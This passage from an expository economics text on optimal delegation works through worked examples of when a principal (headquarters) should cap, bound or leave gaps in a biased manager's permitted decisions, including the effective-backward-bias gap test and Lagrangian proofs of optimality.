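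| Bias | Best delegation set | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.03, 0.57, 1.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.1, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.087 |
| above 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

The gaps are essential here, because at a bias of 0.4 the principal would lose 0.095 under the best cap, almost five times as much as under the best list. In Anesi and Seidmann's jury example, the judge creates such a gap by forbidding conviction on a lesser charge. Jurors who are unsure whether a defendant committed murder may be tempted to convict on that charge as a compromise.

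When the bias rises from 0.3 to 0.4, all three permitted decisions rise. Neither set contains the other, so the discretion version of the ally principle fails. A more biased manager is more tempted to move up the list, so headquarters raises the amounts. Small increases in the bias usually have this effect. Headquarters removes the highest decision and leaves the others unchanged only at certain critical values, such as 0.5 in the three-state case. A large enough increase in the bias narrows the range, for example from {0.1, 0.7, 1.1} to {0.3, 0.9}.

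For biases between 0.25 and 0.5, the highest permitted decision is above 1, which is higher than headquarters wants in any state. At a bias of 0.4, it is 1.1. If headquarters lowered it to 1, the manager would choose it in the middling market too, instead of the middle decision. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work similarly. A university may have to let a dean offer good candidates overly generous terms so that the dean will dismiss weak ones.

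The appointment version of the ally principle still holds. A slightly less biased manager would make the same choices from the same list, but he would no longer be indifferent between neighbouring decisions. Headquarters could then move the lowest amount on the list down towards what it wants without making him switch to a different decision.

Headquarters is therefore always better off with a less biased manager, but not always with a better-informed one. Suppose there are four states, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the bias is 0.4. With a fully informed manager, the best set is {0.2, 0.6, 0.87}, and headquarters loses about 0.042. If the manager can tell only whether the state is one of the lower two or one of the upper two, headquarters' average ideals in the two cases are 1/6 and 5/6. These are twice as far apart as neighbouring states, so headquarters can offer amounts close to both. The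 best set is then {0.23, 0.9}, and the loss falls to about 0.032. Anesi and Seidmann prove that, with at least four states and for a range of intermediate biases, some less expert agent serves the principal better than a fully informed one.

The gaps between permitted decisions shrink as the number of states grows. With eleven states and a bias of 0.22, the best set has eight decisions, running from about 0.16 to 0.88 at intervals of roughly 0.1. Anesi and Seidmann show that, as states are added, the best set approaches the full range of decisions from b to 1 − b, with the same cap as in the uniform case.

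## Bias that grows or shrinks steadily with the state

The cautious and excitable managers from the introduction disagree with headquarters about how strongly investment should respond to the market, so their bias varies with the state. Melumad and Shibano solved the case in which each party's ideal decision is a linear function of the state with its own slope, losses are quadratic and all states are equally likely. The best set is sometimes an interval and sometimes just two decisions.

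Label each state by the agent's ideal decision again, so that y_A(θ) = θ, with θ uniform between 0 and 1. The principal's ideal is

y_P(θ) = mθ + k.

The slope m measures how strongly the principal wants the decision to respond to the state, relative to how strongly the agent does. From her point of view, the agent overreacts if m is below 1 and underreacts if m is above 1. The bias is b(θ) = (1 − m)θ − k, which is constant only if m = 1.

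Some of the decisions below are negative, so the decision is now the change from last year's budget, still in units of ten million euros. The manager's ideal ranges from no change in the weakest market to an increase of ten million euros in the strongest.

In the first three examples, the parties agree in the middle state, 1/2, and disagree more the further the state is from it. This requires k = (1 − m)/2, which makes the principal's ideal 1/2 + m(θ − 1/2). The average bias is zero, so the parties disagree only about how strongly the decision should respond to the state. The principal loses (m − 1)²/12 under full discretion. With no delegation, she fixes the decision at 1/2 and loses m²/12.

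| Slope m | Best delegation set | Loss with best set | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | every decision from 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/432 | 1/48 | 1/48 |
| 1.5 | full discretion | 1/48 | 1/48 | 3/16 |
| 4 | −0.5 and 1.5 only | 1/3 | 3/4 | 4/3 |

### An agent who overreacts

With m = 0.5, headquarters wants 0.25 + 0.5θ. In the strongest market, the manager wants ten million more and headquarters wants 7.5 million more. In the weakest, he wants no increase and headquarters wants 2.5 million more. Because he wants too much in strong markets and too little in weak ones, headquarters needs a floor as well as a cap.

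As before, the best cap equals the principal's average ideal in the states where it binds. A cap at c binds in states from c to 1, where her average ideal is 0.25 + 0.5(1 + c)/2. Setting this equal to c gives c = 2/3. By symmetry, the best floor is 1/3.

The principal's loss is the same in the upper and lower halves of the range. In the upper half, the manager takes his ideal up to 2/3 and the cap after that, so her total loss is

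2 [∫ (θ/2 − 1/4)² dθ from 1/2 to 2/3 + ∫ (5/12 − θ/2)² dθ from 2/3 to 1] = 2 [1/2592 + 1/1296] = 1/432.

This is a ninth of what she would lose under either full discretion or no delegation.

For any m between 0 and 1, the best set in this family runs from (1 − m)/(2 − m) to 1/(2 − m). It shrinks to the single decision 1/2 as m approaches 0 and widens to full discretion as m approaches 1. The excitable manager from the introduction, who responds one and a half times as strongly as headquarters, has m = 2/3, so headquarters should let him use the middle half of his range.

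### An agent who underreacts a little

With m = 1.5, headquarters wants 1.5θ − 0.25. It would like to cut the budget by 2.5 million in the weakest market and raise it by 12.5 million in the strongest. The manager never wants to go that far. Under full discretion, the principal loses

∫ (θ − 1.5θ + 0.25)² dθ = ∫ (0.25 − 0.5θ)² dθ = 1/48, integrating from 0 to 1.

A cap or floor inside the manager's range would make headquarters worse off, because it would restrain him in the states where headquarters wants him to go further. Permitting larger changes would not help, because he would not choose them while his own ideal was available.

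Headquarters can make the manager respond more strongly only by forbidding moderate decisions. The best pair of decisions to allow is {0.125, 0.875}. He takes the lower one in states below 1/2 and the higher one in states above it, and each equals headquarters' average ideal in the states where he takes it. But the loss is 3/64, more than twice the loss under full discretion, because he now responds only to whether the market is weak or strong.

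### An agent who underreacts a lot

With m = 4, headquarters wants 4θ − 1.5, which runs from a cut of 15 million to an increase of 25 million. The manager still wants something between no change and an increase of 10 million. If he is free to choose, he makes small adjustments when headquarters wants large ones.

Suppose headquarters again permits only two decisions, equally far from 1/2, so that he switches in state 1/2. Its average ideal is −0.5 in the states below 1/2 and 1.5 in the states above, so these are the best two decisions to permit. The principal's loss is

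2 ∫ (−0.5 − 4θ + 1.5)² dθ = 2 ∫ (1 − 4θ)² dθ = 1/3, integrating from 0 to 1/2.

Full discretion costs her 3/4, and a fixed decision costs her 4/3.

The manager would never freely choose either decision. In state 0.6, for example, he wants an increase of 6 million but has to choose between a cut of 5 million and an increase of 15 million. He takes the increase because it is 9 million from his ideal and the cut is 11 million away. Headquarters wants an increase of 9 million in that state. In state 0.9 he again takes the increase of 15 million, and headquarters wants 21 million.

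The gap works because it removes the moderate decisions that a sluggish agent would otherwise choose in every state. If headquarters added a third option of 0.5, every type strictly between 0 and 1 would choose it, since 0.5 is closer to his ideal than either extreme. The loss would rise from 1/3 to 4/3, the same as if headquarters had fixed the budget. Gaps can also motivate an agent to gather information, but here the manager already knows the state.

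A principal may find this set hard to defend in practice. In state 1/2, both parties want an increase of five million, and the rule allows only a cut of five million or an increase of 15 million, so both would welcome an exception. But if the manager expected headquarters to grant one whenever he reported a middling market, he would do so in nearly every state. The result therefore depends heavily on the principal's ability to commit to the rule.

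### Why the switch comes at a slope of 2

In the symmetric family, the best pair of decisions is 1/2 − m/4 and 1/2 + m/4, with a loss of m²/48. Full discretion gives a loss of (m − 1)²/12. For an underreacting agent, the two losses are equal when m − 1 = m/2, or m = 2. The best pair is then {0, 1}, and the principal's loss is 1/12 under either set. The cautious manager from the introduction, who responds half as strongly as headquarters wants, corresponds to m = 2.

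Comparing a gap's harm with its benefit explains why. Suppose a gap of width g lies anywhere inside the manager's range, and let e again be the difference between a type's decision and his ideal. The principal's loss is b² + 2be + e². As with constant bias, the e² terms add g³/12 to her expected loss, because decisions with the gap use the agent's information more coarsely.

With constant bias, the 2be terms cancelled. They no longer do when the bias changes across the gap. By pushing decisions to its two edges, the gap makes them differ more between weaker and stronger markets. This helps a principal who wants a stronger response, and the 2be terms add up to −(m − 1)g³/12. The overall change in her expected loss is therefore

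(2 − m) · g³/12.

Neither k nor the position of the gap matters. Every such gap hurts the principal if m is below 2 and helps her if m is above 2. At m = 2 she is indifferent, so in the symmetric case the set {0, 0.5, 1} also gives her a loss of 1/12.

This calculation covers only gaps inside the manager's range. To compare all sets, Ball and Gao use a formula from earlier work that expresses the principal's payoff in terms of the agent's. Let ℓ(θ) be the agent's loss in state θ, and L₀ the principal's loss under full discretion. In the linear case, the formula becomes

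L = L₀ + (2 − m) E[ℓ(θ)] + (m + k − 1) ℓ(1) − k ℓ(0).

Incentive compatibility implies that ℓ changes with the state at the rate 2(θ − y), where y is the agent's decision. Substituting for y in the principal's loss and integrating by parts then gives the formula.

Suppose m is between 1 and 2 and the parties' lines cross somewhere in the range of states. Then k is between 1 − m and 0, and none of the three weights on the agent's losses is negative. The principal can't do better than to make all those losses zero, which means giving the agent full discretion. This proves that full discretion is the best of all sets for m = 1.5, not just better than the pair.

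If m is above 2, the weight on the agent's average loss is negative. Removing every decision from a delegation set except those that types 0 and 1 take leaves those two types' losses unchanged and cannot reduce any other type's loss. The principal therefore does at least as well, so she never needs to offer more than two decisions. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk find the same threshold using a curvature test that also covers nonlinear ideals.

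The formula also shows why the two decisions lie outside the manager's range. In the symmetric case, suppose the principal starts from {0, 1} and moves each decision outwards by a small amount d. Types 0 and 1 now lose d² each, while the average loss over all types rises by about d/2. When m is above 2, the principal benefits from the rise in average loss, and for small d this benefit outweighs the effect of the losses at types 0 and 1.

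Near m = 2, the choice between full discretion and the best pair matters much more to the agent than to the principal. At m = 2.1, switching from full discretion to the best pair lowers the principal's average loss only from 0.101 to 0.092 but raises the agent's from zero to 0.096. A principal who is unsure whether the slope is slightly above or slightly below 2 therefore risks little by giving full discretion.

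### When the parties do not agree in the middle

Outside the symmetric family, k shifts the principal's line up or down. If m is below 2, the best set is still an interval. She needs a cap only if the manager wants more than she does in the strongest market, which means that m + k is below 1. She needs a floor only if he wants less than she does in the weakest market, which means that k is positive. The averaging condition then gives

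cap = (2k + m)/(2 − m) and floor = 2k/(2 − m).

With m = 1 and k = −b, the cap is 1 − 2b. This is the earlier cap of 1 − b, measured from the manager's lowest ideal in that case, b. If the formula gives a cap below 0 or a floor above 1, the principal does best by allowing only one decision.

For m above 2, Amador and colleagues restate Melumad and Shibano's result. Two extreme decisions are best if k is between 1 − m and 0, so that headquarters wants less than the manager in the weakest market and more in the strongest. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two decisions and τ the state in which the manager switches from one to the other. Then

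y₁ = (m − 2)τ² + 2(1 + k)τ − k − m/2 and y₂ = 2τ − y₁,

where τ solves

2(m − 2)²τ³ + 3(m − 2)(1 + 2k)τ² + [4k(k + 2) − 2m(k − 1) − m²]τ − k(m + 2k) = 0.

The formula for y₁ sets the best distance between the two decisions for a given switching state, and the cubic equation picks the best switching state. The relevant solution has y₁ below 0 and y₂ above 1. (The April 2025 draft by Amador and colleagues has an extra 2 on the left-hand side of the cubic. This must be a misprint, since τ = 1/2 would then fail in the symmetric example with m = 4.)

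The next table keeps m at 4 and raises k, so that headquarters wants larger budgets in every state.

| k | Best delegation set | Switching state | Loss with best set | Loss with full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| −1 | −0.70 and 1.48 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | −1.17 and 1.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 2 only | none | 1.33 | 3.00 |

When k rises from −1.5 to −1, headquarters wants five million more in every state, but both permitted decisions fall. If headquarters raised both by five million, to {0, 2}, the midpoint would be 1 and the manager would choose 0 in every state below 1. The loss would be 7/3, more than the loss from a fixed budget. Headquarters has to lower the low decision to make it less attractive to the manager, so that he chooses the large increase more often.

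At k = −1, headquarters' average ideal is about −0.22 in the states where the manager takes the low decision and 1.78 in the states where he takes the high one. The two decisions in the best set are lower, at −0.70 and 1.48, because lowering either one moves the switching state down.

As k approaches 0, the low decision becomes so extreme that the manager chooses it only in the weakest markets. When k is 0 or more, headquarters should stop delegating and fix the decision at its average ideal decision, m/2 + k. For example, if m = 4 and k = 0.5, headquarters fixes an increase of 25 million, although the manager never wants more than 10 million.

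A second decision is no use to headquarters when m is above 2 and k is at least 0. Suppose headquarters offered two decisions with a switching state τ between 0 and 1, which is also their midpoint. The manager would take the lower decision in states from 0 to τ, where headquarters' average ideal is mτ/2 + k. This average is above τ, so headquarters would prefer the higher decision for these states as a group and would gain by removing the lower one. The same argument in reverse rules out delegation when k is 1 − m or less, because the manager then wants at least as much as headquarters in every state.

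A pair of extremes is therefore worthwhile only if the manager, besides disagreeing strongly about responsiveness, wants to invest too much in weak markets and too little in strong ones. If he wants too much in every market, or too little in every market, headquarters can't use his information at all once m exceeds 2, even though both want to invest more in stronger markets.

### When the agent would rather not be asked

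Melumad and Shibano find that both parties welcome a procedure for using the agent's information only when their disagreement is mild. Earlier research, they say, suggested that both would welcome one. With enough disagreement, communication benefits the decision maker and harms the agent. A delegation set counts as communication here because it is equivalent to a rule based on the agent's report.

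In the example with m = 4, headquarters would fix an increase of five million if it had no information from the manager, and the manager's average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With the best delegation set, it is 7/12, or about 0.583, seven times as much. He is worse off in every state strictly between 0 and 1. In state 0.6, for example, the fixed increase would be one million away from his ideal, while the option he prefers from the set is nine million away.

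In the symmetric family, the agent's average loss from the best pair is m²/16 − m/8 + 1/12. His average loss without consultation is 1/12, so being consulted hurts him when m is above 2, the same slope at which headquarters abandons the interval. He gains from being consulted when m is below 2. With m = 0.5, for example, the interval from 1/3 to 2/3 reduces his average loss from 1/12 to 2/81, or about 0.025.

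Melumad and Shibano find that the informed party can also lose when the decision maker cannot commit to a rule. They suggest this may help explain why laws and regulations sometimes limit the information decision makers can demand, and why some parties try to avoid talking before a decision.

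## Any pattern of bias: the test for where to leave gaps

When all states are equally likely and the bias is constant or changes linearly with the state, either every gap inside the manager's range hurts headquarters or none does. But the two parties may disagree in only some states. Suppose they agree in ordinary markets, but the manager becomes too cautious in a boom. Let each state θ be the manager's ideal decision, so that y_A(θ) = θ, with all states between 0 and 1 equally likely. Headquarters also wants θ up to state 0.75. Above that it wants 4θ − 2.25, which is 17.5 million euros in the strongest market, compared with the manager's ten million.

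In ordinary markets, a gap would only do harm. In a boom, this manager reacts as sluggishly as the one for whom two extreme decisions were best. Headquarters therefore needs a test it can apply separately to each part of the range.

*Optimal delegation* provides a test for where to leave gaps. Alonso and Matouschek allow any distribution of the state and any bias that varies continuously with it. The principal has quadratic loss, but the agent's loss only needs to be symmetric around his ideal decision, because he then takes the permitted decision nearest to it.

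### Backward and forward bias

The test uses a function called the effective backward bias,

T(θ) = F(θ) [y_A(θ) − E(y_P(z) | z ≤ θ)].

It compares the ideal of type θ with what the principal wants on average in all states up to θ, and multiplies the difference by the probability of those states. The effective forward bias makes the same comparison with the states above:

S(θ) = (1 − F(θ)) [y_A(θ) − E(y_P(z) | z ≥ θ)].

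In state 0.8 the timid manager wants 8 million. Headquarters wants about 4.05 million on average in the states below and 13.5 million in the states above. This gives T(0.8) = 0.8 × 0.395 = 0.316 and S(0.8) = 0.2 × (−0.55) = −0.11.

T and S measure how the principal's expected loss changes when she moves a floor or a cap. If she sets a floor at θ, every type below θ takes θ, and raising the floor increases her expected loss at the rate 2T(θ), so a positive T means the floor is too high. If she sets a cap at θ, raising it increases her expected loss at the rate 2S(θ), so a negative S means the cap is too low. The earlier averaging conditions for the best floor and the best cap are T = 0 and S = 0.

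The two functions always add up to θ − E(y_P), the difference between the type's ideal and the principal's overall average ideal, so either one determines the other.

### The weight on pleasing each type

The shape of T also determines where gaps help. To see why, write the principal's payoff in terms of the agent's. The agent's best attainable payoff from a set D is

V(θ) = max over y in D of θy − y²/2.

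As the state rises, this payoff grows at a rate equal to the decision he takes, so V′(θ) = y(θ). The principal's payoff −(y − y_P)² equals 2(y_P y − y²/2) − y_P², and she cannot influence the last term. She therefore wants to maximise the expected value of y_P y − y²/2, which we can call W. Since y_P = θ − b,

y_P y − y²/2 = (θy − y²/2) − by = V − bV′.

Taking the expectation gives W = ∫ (Vf − bfV′) dθ. Integrating the second term by parts moves the derivative from V to bf:

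W = b(0)f(0)V(0) − b(1)f(1)V(1) + ∫ [f + (bf)′] V dθ.

The expression in square brackets is T″. With y_A(θ) = θ, the definition of T becomes T(θ) = ∫ (θ − y_P(z)) f(z) dz, integrating from 0 to θ. Its first derivative is F + bf and its second is f + (bf)′. The principal's payoff is therefore

W = b(0)f(0)V(0) − b(1)f(1)V(1) + ∫ T″(θ) V(θ) dθ.

This generalises the formula used in the linear case, which Ball and Gao write with the states labelled by the principal's ideal. With it, we can treat the principal as if she cared directly about how well off each type is, with weight T″(θ) on type θ and separate weights on the lowest and highest types. She gains from making types better off where T″ is positive, which favours letting them have their ideal decisions, and from making them worse off where T″ is negative.

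The weight has two parts, f and (bf)′. The density f reflects the value of using the agent's information and is never negative, while (bf)′ reflects how the bias changes. If the principal fills in a gap, types in its lower half choose more than before and types in its upper half choose less. This helps her if the upper types were the ones inclined to choose too much, so a bias that rises with the state favours permitting the decisions in the gap, and one that falls favours forbidding them.

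### The gap test

Now suppose the set permits every decision from s to t, both within the agent's range, and the principal considers forbidding everything strictly between them. Types below the midpoint fall back to s and lose (θ − s)²/2 each. Types above it move up to t and lose (t − θ)²/2. Multiplying these losses by T″ and integrating by parts twice gives the change in her payoff:

change in W = (t − s) [T((s + t)/2) − average of T over [s, t]].

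The gap helps her exactly when T at the midpoint is above its average across the gap. Where T is convex (curves upwards), the midpoint value is never above the average, so no gap there helps. Every gap helps where T is strictly concave.

In the linear case with equally likely states, T″ is 2 − m, so the test reproduces the switch at a slope of 2. It also gives the same change in the principal's expected loss as before, (2 − m)g³/12 for a gap of width g, because that loss changes by −2 times the change in W.

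The test can be shown on a graph of T with decisions on the horizontal axis. Below the agent's range T is zero, and above it T continues as the straight line θ − E(y_P). The total area for a delegation set is the area under T over the permitted stretches, plus the area over each gap under a flat line drawn at T's height at the gap's midpoint. The principal wants the set with the largest total area.

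Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk show that the same calculation solves a persuasion problem, in which the principal lets the agent decide freely but controls what he learns about a uniformly distributed quantity. Telling him only that the quantity lies in a certain range affects her payoff in the same way as forbidding that range of decisions in the delegation problem.

### The timid manager's best set

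For the timid manager, T″ is 1 up to state 0.75 and −2 above it. Headquarters should therefore leave no gap that lies wholly below 7.5 million, but should forbid some decisions above that.

| Forbidden investments, in millions | Principal's loss |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0469 |
| between 5 and 7.5 | 0.0482 |
| between 7.5 and 10 | 0.0443 |
| between 5 and 10 | 0.0417 |
| between 5.05 and 11.05, and above 11.05 | 0.0346 |

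The last row shows the best set. It lets the manager invest any amount up to about 5.05 million, or exactly 11.05 million, and reduces headquarters' loss by about a quarter compared with full discretion. A fixed budget would be far worse, with a loss of about 0.2.

The best gap extends well into the range where the parties agree completely, so a principal who looked only at where they disagree would make it too small. On its own, a gap between 5 and 7.5 million is harmful. But if headquarters already forbids investments between 7.5 and 10 million, also forbidding the lower range makes the manager switch to 10 million at state 0.75 instead of 0.875. He then invests heavily in more of the booms, which is worth more to headquarters than the investments it loses in ordinary markets.

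The high option is also a compromise. The manager chooses it in states above about 0.805, where headquarters wants 13.6 million on average. If headquarters raised the option to that amount, he would choose it less often.

### When delegation has any value

Without delegation, the principal sets the decision at her average ideal, E(y_P). Alonso and Matouschek establish exactly when she can do better by delegating. In Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk's version of the result, the fixed decision is optimal if T(θ) ≤ 0 for every θ below E(y_P) and S(θ) ≥ 0 for every θ above it. They credit Alonso and Matouschek with showing that these conditions are also necessary under quadratic loss.

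Because T and S add up to θ − E(y_P), the result has an equivalent form that is easier to apply. Delegation has value if and only if, for some state θ,

E(y_P(z) | z ≤ θ) < y_A(θ) < E(y_P(z) | z ≥ θ).

Such a state is enough because it lets the principal improve on any fixed decision. Suppose the fixed decision is above y_A(θ). The principal can add a second decision, equally far below y_A(θ). The agent is indifferent between the two in state θ, so he takes the new one in all lower states. Her average ideal in those states is below y_A(θ), and therefore closer to the new decision than to the old one, so she gains. If the fixed decision is below y_A(θ), she adds a higher decision instead. If it equals y_A(θ), she replaces it with two decisions, one on each side.

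For example, when headquarters faces the sluggish manager from the linear case with m = 4 and k = −0.5, its best fixed decision is 1.5. In state 0.25, the manager's ideal is also 0.25, which lies between headquarters' average ideal in lower states (0) and in higher states (2). Reflecting 1.5 in 0.25 gives a second option, −1. Adding it reduces headquarters' loss from 1.33 to 1.02, close to the 1.00 it gets from the best pair of options.

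The condition holds whenever both parties' ideals rise with the state and they agree in some state between the lowest and the highest. The principal then wants a lower decision than the agreed one in lower states and a higher one in higher states. Delegation therefore has some value, however much the parties disagree in the other states.

If the agent always wants more than the principal, only the second inequality can fail. Suppose the bias is constant, the states are equally likely, and each state θ is labeled by the principal's preferred decision. The second inequality is then θ + b < (1 + θ)/2, which holds for some state only if b is below 1/2, the limit found earlier.

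### When an interval is best

Alonso and Matouschek also give necessary and sufficient conditions for an interval to be the best set. Suppose the floor s and the cap c both lie strictly inside the agent's range. As Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk restate them, the conditions are:

- T is convex between s and c.
- T(s) = 0, and T(θ) ≤ 0 for every θ below s.
- S(c) = 0, and S(θ) ≥ 0 for every θ above c.

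The first condition means the principal cannot gain by cutting a gap out of the interval. The two equalities are the averaging conditions for the floor and the cap. The inequalities mean she cannot gain by adding a decision outside the interval. If S were negative at some θ above the cap, for instance, she could also permit the decision as far above θ as the cap is below it. Types above θ would take this new decision, and her average ideal in those states would be closer to the new decision than to the cap.

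If the interval has no effective floor, the condition at s becomes y_P(0) ≤ y_A(0), which means the principal's ideal in the lowest state is no higher than the agent's. If the interval has no effective cap, the condition at c becomes y_P(1) ≥ y_A(1). Full discretion is therefore best if T is convex throughout and the agent's ideals in the lowest and highest states are no more extreme than the principal's.

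These conditions are weaker than the earlier limit on how fast the density can fall, because T has to be convex only between the floor and the cap. With a constant bias, T″ is f + bf′, so the density can fall at any rate among types above the cap, who all take the same decision, as long as S stays non-negative there.

### What other sets can look like

Even when no interval is best, the curvature of T limits what the best set can contain. Where T is strictly convex, the best set includes no decisions, one decision or an interval. If it included two decisions with a gap between them, filling the gap would raise the principal's payoff.

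Where T is strictly concave, the best set includes at most two decisions, because if it included more, the principal would do better by forbidding all but the lowest and highest of them. Where T is a straight line, she is indifferent between leaving a gap and filling it, as she was at a slope of exactly 2.

The principal never needs to allow more than one decision below the agent's range of ideal decisions and one above it. The lowest type's ideal is 0, so every type prefers the highest negative decision allowed to any other negative one. Similarly, every type prefers the lowest allowed decision above 1 to any higher one.

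For the simplest shapes of T, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use these restrictions to describe the optimal delegation set completely. Some of its parts may be absent in a particular case.

| T over the agent's range | Form of the best set |
|---|---|
| convex | an interval |
| concave | at most two decisions |
| convex, then concave | an interval and one higher decision |
| concave, then convex | one lower decision and an interval |

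The timid manager's set is of the third kind. The linear case covers only the first two kinds, because its T″ has the same sign in every state.

The principal still has to calculate where the intervals end and where the separate decisions lie. If the set is an interval plus one higher decision, she has to choose the top of the interval and the higher decision together, since both affect where the agent switches. When T changes curvature more than once, she may also have to compare several kinds of set. For example, if T is concave only in the middle, the best set may have intervals on both sides of a gap, or it may stop below the concave stretch.

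Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk provide a way to check whether a candidate delegation set is optimal. It uses a line that follows the graph of T over the permitted stretches and, over each gap, follows the tangent to T at the gap's midpoint. All decisions below the lowest permitted one count as one gap, and all those above the highest count as another. If the line is convex and never falls below T, the candidate is optimal.

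The area under this line equals the candidate's total area on the graph, because a straight line over a gap has the same area under it as a flat line at its midpoint height. For any other set, replacing T with the higher line can only increase the area, and no set's area can exceed the full area under a convex line.

In the timid manager's case, the tangent at 0.805 has a slope of about 0.64. It meets T exactly at 0.505, where the interval ends, and stays above T elsewhere in the gap. At 1.105 it meets the line of slope 1 that continues T above the agent's range. The whole line is convex, so headquarters has found the best possible set, even counting sets with more gaps.

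A candidate that fails the check may still be optimal, because the check compares it with everything a persuader could do. For example, a persuader could reveal the same information about values that are not next to each other, and no delegation set corresponds to doing so. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk report that a candidate that fails the check is not optimal if, roughly speaking, T has at most one peak inside the range.

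### Closer aims

Alonso and Matouschek study what determines the agent's discretion and the principal's willingness to delegate. They find that the best delegation set is a single interval if the two parties' preferences are similar enough.

Suppose the principal's ideal moves towards the agent's, so that the bias in every state shrinks to a fraction λ of what it was. The weight T″ then becomes f + λ(bf)′, which approaches f as λ approaches zero. If f stays above some positive number and (bf)′ is bounded, T is therefore convex once λ is small enough. For the timid manager, T is convex when λ is 1/3 or less. Headquarters then responds to a boom no more than twice as strongly as he does, and full discretion is best.

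Even a small bias can make a gap optimal if it falls quickly as the state rises. When states are equally likely, T″ = 1 + b′, so T is concave wherever the bias falls by more than one unit for each unit of the state. A bias that never exceeds 0.01 in either direction can fall this fast if it drops from 0.01 to −0.01 over a very short range of states. The best set then has a gap, but the principal loses at most 0.0001 under full discretion, so the gap is worth very little to her.

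Moving the aims closer in this way also never makes a principal unwilling to delegate if she was willing before. Her average ideal over the states up to θ moves towards the agent's average ideal in those states, which is below y_A(θ). Her average ideal over the states above θ moves towards the agent's average there, which is above y_A(θ). So if the condition for valuable delegation held before, it still holds.

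It is less clear that a better-aligned agent gets more discretion. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) reports that Holmström established this version of the ally principle for interval sets under fairly general conditions. It adds, citing Alonso and Matouschek, that this version can fail for other sets.

Suppose the timid manager's disagreement with headquarters shrinks by a third, so that in a boom headquarters responds three times as strongly as he does instead of four. The best set changes from "up to 5.05 million, or 11.05 million" to "up to 5.85 million, or 10.52 million". The interval grows and the gap narrows, which gives him more freedom in most markets. But he loses the option of investing 11.05 million, so neither set contains the other. Headquarters no longer needs such a large investment in a boom, and it can get him to make the large investment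 while forbidding fewer moderate ones.

### More uncertainty

A principal who knows less about the state has more to gain from the agent's information. The condition for valuable delegation reflects this when states are equally likely and both ideals rise with the state. If the range of possible states widens at both ends, then for any θ inside the old range, the principal's average ideal falls in the lower states and rises in the higher states. If y_A(θ) was between these two averages before, it still is, so delegation is still valuable.

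Laussel and Long (2019) find a similar effect on the width of the interval in a political model. A median voter writes a constitution for a future politician who will know both the state and his own preferred policy. The voter should impose a floor and a cap, and the interval between them should be wider when the state is more uncertain.

The result for equally likely states does not hold for every increase in uncertainty. With other distributions, a wider spread can raise or lower the best cap, or stop an interval from being best, as the case of constant bias showed.

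Greater uncertainty can even end delegation if the principal's ideal does not always rise with the state. Suppose headquarters regards extreme markets as bubbles or panics that will soon reverse, so its ideal is θ − 8(θ − 1/2)³. Near state 1/2, it wants almost the same investment as the manager, but it wants to invest nothing in the strongest market and ten million in the weakest. If the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, headquarters gains by delegating. If the range widens to 0 to 1, its average ideal is five million both below state 1/2 and above it, so the condition fails there. It also fails at every other state, so headquarters should fix the investment at five million.

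## Proving a set optimal when losses are not quadratic

The gap test requires the principal's loss to be quadratic. Suppose instead that large investments strain the rest of the firm, so that an investment of y costs other divisions y³/6, and that the manager ignores this cost. Headquarters' payoff is then no longer quadratic, and headquarters can no longer use its average ideal decision to determine whether to raise or lower a limit.

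To cover such cases, let the agent's payoff be θy + h(y), as before, where h is strictly concave, and let the principal's payoff be w(θ, y), concave in y. The derivative w_y is the rate at which the principal's payoff rises with the decision y. At the agent's ideal decision, −w_y is the principal's gain per unit from a slightly lower decision. With suitably scaled quadratic loss, this gain equals the bias.

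### Guess a set, then verify it

Economists usually prove a set optimal with the Lagrangian method. They guess the best set, attach a weight called a multiplier to each of the agent's incentive constraints, and check that the guess maximises the resulting expression.

Let V(θ) be the payoff of type θ under a rule y(θ), and let Y(θ) be the integral of y from 0 to θ. As an earlier section explained, the rule is incentive-compatible if it never falls and V(θ) = V(0) + Y(θ) for every type. The Lagrangian adds these constraints to the principal's expected payoff:

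L = E[w(θ, y(θ))] + ∫ [V(θ) − V(0) − Y(θ)] dΛ(θ).

Here Λ is the running total of the multipliers, starting from the lowest type. It can fall as well as rise because each constraint is an equality. We choose Λ to be zero at both ends.

Under any incentive-compatible rule, the expression in square brackets is zero, so L equals the principal's expected payoff. Suppose the guess gives a higher L than every other rule that never falls, including rules that are not incentive-compatible. Then no incentive-compatible rule can be better for the principal.

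The case of constant bias and equally likely states shows how this works. Label each state by the principal's ideal, so that her payoff is θy − y²/2 and the agent's is (θ + b)y − y²/2, with b no more than 1/2. The guess is a cap at 1 − b, which binds for types above 1 − 2b. Let Λ equal b for types up to 1 − 2b and 1 − θ for higher types. Collecting terms gives

L = bV(0) + ∫ V(θ) dθ + bV(1 − 2b) − ∫ (θ − 1 + b) y(θ) dθ,

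where the first integral runs from 0 to 1 − 2b and the second from 1 − 2b to 1.

The terms in V are largest under the cap, which gives all the types in them their ideal decision. In the last integral, θ − 1 + b averages zero. If the decision rises with the state, larger decisions go with larger values of θ − 1 + b, so the integral is positive and L is lower. If the decision is constant, as it is under the cap, the integral is zero. The cap therefore makes every term as favourable as possible, so it is the best of all sets.

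Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos developed this method in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) to find when a minimum-savings rule is best. Amador and Bagwell extended it to the general delegation problem in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (2013). The saver in the 2006 model could leave part of the budget unspent, so the constraints were inequalities and the Lagrangian was automatically concave. In the delegation problem, the constraints are equalities, so the Lagrangian may not be concave, and a rule that satisfies the first-order conditions may not maximise it.

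### The curvature ratio and the conditions for a cap

The Lagrangian can lose its concavity where Λ falls. There the constraints put negative weight on the agent's payoff, which is concave in the decision, and this adds a convex term. The principal's own concavity can make up for it if she dislikes large misses enough compared with the agent. Amador and Bagwell measure this with a single number,

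κ = the smallest value of w_yy(θ, y) / h″(y) over all states and feasible decisions,

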